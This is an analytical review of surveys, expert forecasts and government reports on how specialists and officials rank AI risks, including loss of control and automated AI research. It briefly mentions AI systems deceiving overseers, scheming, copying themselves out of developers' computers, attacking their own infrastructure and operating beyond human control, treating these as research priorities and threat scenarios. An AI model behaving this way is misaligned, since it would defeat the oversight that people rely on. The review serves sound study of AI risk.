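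The gap is far wider for deaths on a global scale. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts in the institute's 2022 tournament put the probability of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. They attribute the difference from their own results to the tournament's stricter definition of a catastrophe, which required roughly 800 million deaths instead of one million.

### Experts, superforecasters and the speed of progress

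Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a somewhat higher probability than experts did. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times that of superforecasters. The two studies used different people four years apart, but together they suggest that superforecasters expect serious accidents and doubt that AI will wipe out humanity. Superforecasters have a good record on political and economic questions over a year or two, but little evidence shows how well they predict AI decades ahead.

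The ninth wave also asked forecasters to imagine two futures for AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts. "Global catastrophe" means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
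|---|---|---|
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of global catastrophe from any cause | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress raises the risk of global catastrophe this century fivefold but raises cybercrime losses by only about 50%. How people rank near-term and long-run dangers may therefore depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt protective measures before a global one.

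These forecasts also show how much risk the Delphi study's time limit leaves out. In the rapid scenario, the risk is one percentage point by 2030 and ten by 2100. In the slow scenario, the risk by 2030 is 4% of the risk by 2100.

Whether the near-term event or the global catastrophe ranks higher depends on whether one ranks them by probability or by expected severity. The median expert thought an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage far more likely by 2050 than a global catastrophe (62%, against 1% with slow progress). But 1% of 800 million deaths is 8 million, while 62% of 50 deaths is 31. These numbers are only illustrative, because the smaller event could kill many more than 50 people and medians are not averages, but the gap is so large that global catastrophe would probably rank first by expected deaths even if its probability were a hundred times lower. The Delphi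 scale, by contrast, gives 800 million deaths and a $100 billion loss the same score of 5.

It is not always clear which catastrophes to blame on AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a global catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. One forecaster might count a nuclear war that started after an AI system gave a false warning as an AI catastrophe, while another might not, so part of the disagreement may be about how to classify catastrophes.

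For the rapid scenario, the panel's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. When the forecast assumed no particular speed of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. Authoritarian control was also among the leading concerns in the AI Impacts survey, and power centralization ranked high on all three of the Delphi study's measures.

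Experts and superforecasters both estimated a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Experts disagree about how much weight the rapid scenario deserves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

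## Surveys and interviews of safety specialists and frontier researchers

AI safety specialists know the arguments about losing control of AI better than most AI researchers do, but many of them chose the field because those arguments had convinced them. Researchers at frontier AI companies are self-selected in a similar way. Either group's high estimates of the danger are therefore unlikely to persuade a skeptic, but the disagreements within each group are informative, because people who all accept the danger can still disagree about how it would arise and which work to fund next.

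### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 (56%) responded. According to Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), the median respondent saw about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

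Respondents then estimated how likely each of five causes was, assuming such a catastrophe had happened. Three of the causes involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that developers accidentally train to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured targets instead of what people care about. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war that AI helped bring about. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

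No cause stood out. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual specialists disagreed sharply, and every cause received 70% or more from at least one of them. The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios together, which left about half for wars, misuse and possibilities that few people had written about.

Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank highest, because people could cause a catastrophe with AI before anyone built a superintelligent system. He also noticed that respondents in policy leaned slightly toward war and misuse, while those in technical work leaned toward technical failures. Respondents had low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6 ("completely certain").

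In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them want. The median answer was 30%, three times the median in the earlier survey. Bensinger's question left out deliberate misuse, so its median should have been lower, if anything.

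Part of the gap comes from who answered. MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than other respondents, with a median of 70%, and they made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents. But the median was still 26% among people who named a different employer. The answer format probably contributed too. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. His wording was also broader. As one respondent pointed out, a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best possible one.

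Specialists can misjudge their own field as well. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would see more than a 10% chance of disaster from unsolved technical safety problems. On a similar question in his later survey, 11 of 19 respondents (58%) did.

### Where safety leaders want more resources

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers put the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the median for a similar outcome from AI within 100 years was 5%. The comparison is rough, because the summit question covered every cause of disaster, including nuclear war.

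The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into several problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Respondents most strongly supported more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. That problem averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the classic long-run control risk, averaged −0.14.

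Respondents chose up to three fields that they thought needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen fields.

These answers concern which problems should get priority for *extra* resources, so they don't show that the leaders consider misaligned AI a minor danger. Misalignment already dominated this community's discussions when Clarke and colleagues surveyed it. One respondent explained that all the problems deserved much more support and that the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

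The question was also ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have assumed that more money for one problem meant less for another, while others assumed the total budget would grow. The critic also objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had recommended memos urging more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the question before reading them.

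Leaders who saw an even chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance by 2033. So although survey researchers usually classify loss of control as a long-term risk, many of these leaders don't see it as a distant one.

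### Which technical problems specialists put first

Other teams have asked specialists to rank research problems instead of dangers. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew.

Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about an area. For "importance", the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For "tractability", it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25. The table shows the top eight areas, with the number of raters in parentheses.

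| Place | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive or persuade people, scheme, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
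| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding and addressing hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

Most of these areas involve measuring or monitoring AI systems. Researchers can do this work on present models, but much of its value is in warning about later ones. A test for deception might catch a chatbot that misleads its users today, or give an early sign that a more capable system would hide its aims from its overseers. The list therefore doesn't divide neatly into near-term and long-run problems.

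The emphasis on quick progress lowered the ranking of some control problems. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Getting a model to reveal what it knows scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. A funder with more money or patience could reasonably rank these problems differently.

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it a 5, and if two of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to sixth. The high score for finding hidden abilities is much more reliable because it comes from sixteen raters.

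*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later exercise focused on security, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by sharing information about incidents and then permission rules for AI agents. These measures mostly protect existing systems. Studying "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important areas.

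Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing. Standards for such testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The participants set the rankings, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The research organization RAND asked outside reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a broader list of research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight, without ranking them. It describes behavior that undermines control both as a practical problem for safety testing now and as an early warning of loss of control. It notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other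 AI, so human staff may struggle to understand the oversight itself.

### Field's interviews on automating AI research

Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed researchers about common objections to AI risk, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" is a version in which progress keeps accelerating until it no longer depends on people.

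Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 accepted. Seven had written papers on relevant topics, eight came from conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. The team looked for people with contrary views.

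Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had three parts. Field first asked how AI would speed up AI research and what signs would show that this was happening. He then asked whether companies would release AI systems that could do such research, and how the interviewee's colleagues talked about the subject. Finally, he asked about risks and possible responses, including how worried interviewees were about automated AI research "compared to other AI risks".

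Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result isn't comparable to the rankings from large surveys, because Field recruited people partly because they studied the subject and discussed it with them for most of an hour before asking them to compare it with other risks. He also developed the answer categories by himself and used the AI model Claude to classify some of the interviewees' positions, and no second person independently coded the transcripts.

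The interviewees' reasons also make the result hard to read as a ranking. In 18 transcripts, interviewees worried that automated research would make all other AI risks worse. One company researcher called this "kind of like a superset worry". Anyone who sees it that way will naturally rank it above cyberattacks or engineered viruses, because it includes them. In 17 transcripts, interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but Field found it in only six transcripts.

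### How a long-run risk becomes a near-term one

Most interviewees expected automation to come gradually. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. One professor predicted that in the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field explains the pessimists' argument that people could lose control of AI development without any system rebelling. Once research goes better without human oversight, companies have a reason to remove it, and a company that keeps it may fall behind its competitors.

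Automation would also bring later dangers closer. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI capable of escaping human control is twenty years away at the present pace of research. If automation made research five times faster from now on, that AI would arrive in four years, but laws and public institutions would not speed up to match. The danger would then fall within the five years that the Delphi study covered.

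Many of these researchers see improvements in the AI programming tools they already use as steps toward an eventual loss of control, so they don't treat present tools and that long-run risk as rival concerns.

Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the matter, half expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research for internal use, so outsiders might not see the change coming. Four expected public release, and the other six thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. Companies could gain more by using scarce computing power for their own research than by selling access to it, although their need for revenue is a reason to sell.

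### The skeptics' reasons

Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but Field found doubts in 16 of the 25 interviews that the improvements would build on one another fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. At least eleven people must have expressed these doubts and still called automated research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The two views are consistent, because a large but limited speedup could still leave too little time for safety work.

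Computing power was the constraint interviewees raised most often, in eleven interviews. An AI system may produce thousands of ideas for better models, but testing them requires chips and electricity, which better software cannot supply immediately. Five interviews included doubts about whether there would be enough good data. Some interviewees regarded these limits as engineering problems that companies could solve, while others thought they might prevent runaway growth.

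Fifteen interviewees also distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth researching, and they often expected the latter to be harder to automate. A computer can check whether a program runs, but there is no comparable test for whether an unusual idea will change the field. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick the exceptional ideas in advance.

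A researcher at a frontier company agreed that AI was already improving AI but rejected the idea that this would be a sudden event. The researcher expected the process to remain gradual, so people would be able to watch it happen. That is a reason for less alarm only if they can also respond in time.

### Companies and universities

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more skeptical about explosive growth. The company researchers all said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One interviewee said that people who raise it in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

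The interviewees offered three explanations for the divide. The first is that company researchers have watched unreleased systems improve and have seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. If this is the reason, outsiders should give their views more weight. The second and third are that companies attract believers and that they have to impress investors, which are reasons to discount what their staff expect. The four former company researchers provide a small check, since they had seen the progress from inside but no longer worked there, and their views were mixed.

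The interviewees also disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from governments or developers if AI crossed them. Some supported them, while others thought they would fail. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, is easier to enforce but may not match the danger, while a broad ban on "self-improvement" could cover ordinary software tools. A limit could also come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. Most of the objections that Field and colleagues quote come from current or former company researchers, who have more to lose from strict rules but also know more about what the rules would cover. Almost all interviewees favored greater transparency, for example by requiring companies to report their progress in automating research.

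The worry and the evidence for it have grown more concrete since the interviews. Some of the milestones that interviewees suggested have been reached, and AI systems have trained and modified other models in experiments with little human help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the claims in a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies and found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research.

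Companies now assess this risk for models they have already built. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support that judgment.

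## Surveys of government and national security professionals

Government officials decide how armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, but researchers have seldom managed to survey them about its dangers. The main exception is the AI Risk Barometer, a project the Institute for Security and Technology began in October 2025. The institute published the results in September 2026. Earlier surveys by the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included some officials.

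### Who answered the AI Risk Barometer

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported and was a partner in the AI Risk Barometer project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the planned subjects, so the plan from the start was to ask about the Future of Life Institute's main concern. Tkeshelashvili and three coauthors, two of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, take sole responsibility for the analysis.

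The team found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people (32%) completed it, 16 of them in an interview. The sample isn't necessarily representative, because the team chose whom to invite, though the response rate was much higher than in the large surveys of AI researchers.

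All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Almost half of this group had served in the Department of Defense, and about a third each in the State Department and the Executive Office of the President. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55% of respondents, and defense and weapons for 35%. Most respondents (85%) dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. The results therefore reflect the views of American security professionals who already work on AI, and officers or diplomats who don't might answer differently.

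### The threats respondents ranked highest

Respondents picked their top three AI threats to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was the most common choice (72%), followed by automated disinformation (51%). Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39% each. Ceding agency could lead to a permanent loss of control, while the other three are near-term concerns.

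The 72% partly reflects how broad the category is. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top.

The survey included more detailed questions about several fields. The last two rows of the table come from optional sections for people with relevant expertise.

| Subject | Respondents | Leading concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security in general | All | Misuse by adversaries | 72% put it in their top three |
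| Military use of AI | All | Operations moving too fast for human command | 62% put it in their top three |
| Information warfare | All | AI influence campaigns that outpace countermeasures | 60% put it in their top three |
| Cybersecurity | 42 | AI finding and exploiting software flaws | 52% rated it critical |
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | Wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations; overreliance on AI under time pressure | 62% put each in their top three |

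Respondents feared their own side's mistakes as well as enemies' effective use of AI. In the nuclear section, they most feared an accidental launch or escalation, perhaps after a false warning, rather than a deliberate attack. Many also considered language models too unreliable to use without detailed human checking. Cybersecurity Dive highlights a related finding that the government cannot verify AI companies' claims about their own products.

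Some of these concerns are about control. Commanders lose control of a battle if AI speeds it up until they can't follow it, even if every system does what its designers intended. Some respondents also argued that poor cybersecurity, a near-term problem, makes a long-run loss of control more likely.

### The probability and timing of losing control

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

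The institute has described this result misleadingly. Its press release reported that 33% of respondents expected the scenario, mistaking the median probability for a share of respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but a median of one in three means that the typical respondent thought it probably would not.

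It is also unclear how bad an event respondents had in mind. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the question concerned AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report's description of the question omits that condition. Other answers suggest that many respondents were not thinking of mass death. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covered a longer period than the one about control. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

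The 33% also does not seem to depend on superintelligence. The median respondent expected AI with human-level intelligence in all fields by 2032 and AI far beyond that level by 2038, two years after the ten-year period ends. Twenty respondents thought AI would never reach that higher level. In written comments, some described a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more tasks, lose the skills to do them and no longer know what they have delegated.

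AI Impacts has not asked researchers a directly comparable question. In 2023, researchers' median estimate was a 10% chance that an inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit. The Barometer's figure is higher despite its ten-year limit, probably because AI can operate outside human control without such extreme consequences.

The questions about extinction are somewhat more comparable. Researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years, while most security professionals chose "below 1%". The security professionals may be less worried about the worst outcome, but their question covered only 50 years and left out disempowerment, and both differences should lower their answers. They also chose from ranges, while the researchers gave exact percentages.

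The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Tkeshelashvili is "sure" that this and the later incidents would have influenced the results.

### How much risk is too much

The survey also asked how high a probability of an AI catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

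The survey's most publicized result compares these limits with respondents' own estimates of the risk. The press release said that "a majority of national security experts" saw the risk as at or above their limit, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of those 56, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 22 put it in a lower range, and nine chose the same range for both. The 61% in the headline combines the 25 and the nine, who together make up less than a third of all respondents. Some of the nine may have thought the risk was below their limit, since someone who estimated it at 2% and accepted up to 4% would have chosen the same range for both.

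A numerical limit would be hard to apply anyway, because nobody can measure the probability of such a catastrophe. Respondents agreed far more about banning particular uses of AI, which a government could write into law:

- 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.
- 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command and communication systems on its own.
- 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.
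- 56% opposed lethal AI weapons that act without human authorization.
- 52% opposed using AI for mass surveillance.

These red lines limit what governments do with AI, and crossing most of them would not show that a system is escaping control. Respondents were split on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Several noted that no procedure exists for acting on such a sign. Among the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, nobody was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Nearly half thought this would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed.

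### Differences between professions

The institute presents the Barometer as a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts, but it has published only combined results for the main questions. Tkeshelashvili and coauthors say that opinions about AI's opportunities differed by profession, but they give no numbers. Respondents disagreed sharply in their written comments. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", while another saw AI "getting more powerful and dangerous sooner". The answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell what either respondent's profession is.

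The optional sections don't settle the matter, because each group of specialists answered different questions. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33% of the 25 respondents thought AI already makes biological weapons meaningfully more likely, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the launch event that she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. One respondent gave a possible reason for doubt, arguing that designing a pathogen matters much less than being able to grow, store and spread it. But Hopkins was describing her own conversations, and nobody has asked a sample of biologists the survey's questions.

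### Earlier surveys by the United Nations and the OECD

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) reports a May 2024 survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, which the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy conducted for a UN advisory body on AI. The office drew on its own and the advisory body's networks and invited more people during the survey to improve regional balance. About 62 respondents (18%) worked in government or elsewhere in the public sector, so the results mostly reflect the views of experts outside the public sector.

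Respondents rated how concerned they were that each of 14 harms would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. The table shows the six harms that worried them most and the three that worried them least.

| Place | Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| 2 | Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
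| 3 | Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| 4 | Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| 5 | Discrimination, especially against marginalized groups | 67% |
| 6 | Use of AI by states to harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| 12 | Harm to workers | 52% |
| 13 | Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control over agents | 42% |
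| 14 | Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control ranks near the bottom, but the question covered only the 18 months ending in November 2025, so it left out even more long-run risk than the Delphi study's five-year limit did. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about eight months after that period ended, so even an expert who foresaw such incidents could have given loss of control a low rating.

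Technical experience made little difference to respondents' level of concern. Those who had trained or developed AI rated their overall concern 3.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.00 for everyone else, and the two groups' ratings differed by at most 0.3 points on any harm. Region mattered a little more for loss of control. Respondents from countries outside the UN's Western group rated unintended autonomous actions at 3.28, compared with 2.95 for those from countries within it.

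In August 2023, the OECD began surveying members of its Expert Group on AI Futures. Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and a German government official led the group, which had more than 65 members by June 2024. According to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024), respondents rated 43 possible risks, along with benefits and policy solutions, on two scales from 0 to 10. "Importance" meant how much governments should focus on an item, considering its probability and the size of its effects. "Actionability" meant how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years.

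This survey comes closer to measuring priority than the other two because it separates how much a risk matters from how much governments could do about it. Risks that scored high on importance and low on actionability went into a category called "heightened attention needed".

The group later settled on ten priority risks, including sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems, and worsening inequality (OECD, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, November 2024).

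Members of the group disagreed about how much attention to give loss of control. Some wanted a dedicated project on human-level AI, including the risk that people would struggle to control it. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one argued that large technology companies often promote it to raise money. At a meeting in June 2024, the group's leaders cited this dispute as an example of a disagreement they could explain to policymakers (OECD, 2024). Members had also wondered whether the survey favored familiar ideas, since people find it easier to rate a danger they have already heard about.

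Disinformation ranked first in the UN poll and second in the Barometer. The two surveys differed in their respondents, lists of dangers and periods, so the lower rank doesn't show that officials' concern about disinformation has fallen since 2024.

### Do security duties explain the ranking?

Security professionals have to anticipate enemies and consider whether equipment will work in a crisis, so their emphasis on adversaries, weapons and reliability is unsurprising. The question also made this emphasis more likely, because people in any job are unlikely to mention biased hiring software when asked about threats to US national security.

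Experts in other fields also worry about misuse. In the UN poll, where fewer than one in five respondents came from the public sector, armed conflict ranked second and malicious use fourth. Malicious use was the most common answer to the UCL survey's open question, and weapons and cyberattacks were the top concerns in the Delphi study. The Barometer's 72% isn't comparable with the UCL survey's 10.6%, because the Barometer gave respondents a list instead of an open question.

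Respondents' duties probably do more to explain their concern about false nuclear warnings and the speed of military decisions, which few other surveys ask about. One respondent pointed out that officers would have no reliable way to check an AI system's warning in the short time available for a nuclear decision. This concern needn't be a bias, because people who have worked with such systems may understand the danger better than AI researchers do. Respondents did not dismiss loss of control either, giving a median answer of 33%.

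An experiment could separate the effect of respondents' profession from the effect of the question's wording. A team could give the Barometer's list of threats to both security professionals and AI researchers, asking half of each group about dangers to national security and the other half about dangers to humanity. If the two professions gave similar rankings when asked the same question, the wording would explain most of the difference.

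## Official reports and government statements

Governments also publish their own views on which AI risks deserve attention, and who controls the wording affects what each document includes. In a scientific assessment, researchers summarize the evidence and can report that experts disagree. A negotiated text contains only what every signatory will accept, so an omission may reflect diplomacy more than opinion. In a political speech, one leader chooses the emphasis, usually to promote a plan. These documents show how officials have weighed long-run control risk against near-term concerns since 2016, though they don't sample opinion as a survey does.

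### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016, the Obama administration released the National Science and Technology Council's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

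One reason was that the council thought AI as capable as a person across all mental tasks was at least decades away, a view it called the consensus of private-sector experts. The two officials who signed the covering letter thought such AI "very unlikely" within twenty years. The council also pointed to the field's history of excessive optimism. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

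The council also argued that the right policies in the near to medium term would be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the long-run fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle present security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on later ones.

This argument works for some policies. For instance, securing computers against human hackers also makes them harder for a rogue AI system to break into. The argument fails when a precaution against a distant danger is burdensome today. A government that believed the long-run fears might require developers to show that they could control a system before building it, but one that dismissed those fears would have little reason to.

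The council could leave that choice to its successors if it had decades, but the expert forecasts in its footnote ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In 2026 the median respondent to the AI Risk Barometer expected human-level AI by 2032, four years before the end of the council's twenty-year period.

According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), President Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security concerns, and he thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away".

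### The Bletchley Declaration

In October 2023 the UK government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, covering harms to society, misuse and loss of control. According to the paper, many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, while others saw a real possibility of a permanent catastrophe.

About a week later, the government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In a press release, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had reached a "world-first agreement" there. China and the United States signed. The agreed text is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

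The declaration begins with AI already used in housing, employment, health care and justice. It lists fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight among the issues to address and calls them all "critically important". It then turns to the most capable models, where substantial risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

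The Bletchley Declaration discusses near-term problems first, but its signatories committed themselves mainly to work on frontier AI. They called understanding its risks "especially urgent", and the joint agenda at the end covers only those risks. For the near-term problems, they mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere.

The declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" could describe a chatbot that ignores its instructions or a system that nobody can ever shut down. The declaration gives no probabilities or dates and doesn't mention extinction, so a government could sign it whether it considered a machine takeover absurd or feared one within a decade. The text is good evidence that 28 countries considered control problems fit for joint work, but poor evidence of how any country ranked them.

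### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The summit also led to a "State of the Science" report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which was announced in a written statement to the UK Parliament. It grew into the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in 2025. The second came out on February 3, 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

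Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experts who write the report have full discretion over its content and make no specific policy recommendations. In the UN's climate assessments, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A country's place on the AI panel therefore doesn't mean its government accepts every finding.

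Bengio, the chair, has argued elsewhere that superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks, so he was not a neutral choice. However, the contributors hold differing views, and the passages on loss of control report disagreement instead of adopting his position.

### How the report orders risks

The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, manipulation and harmful AI-generated content, according to Computer Weekly. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

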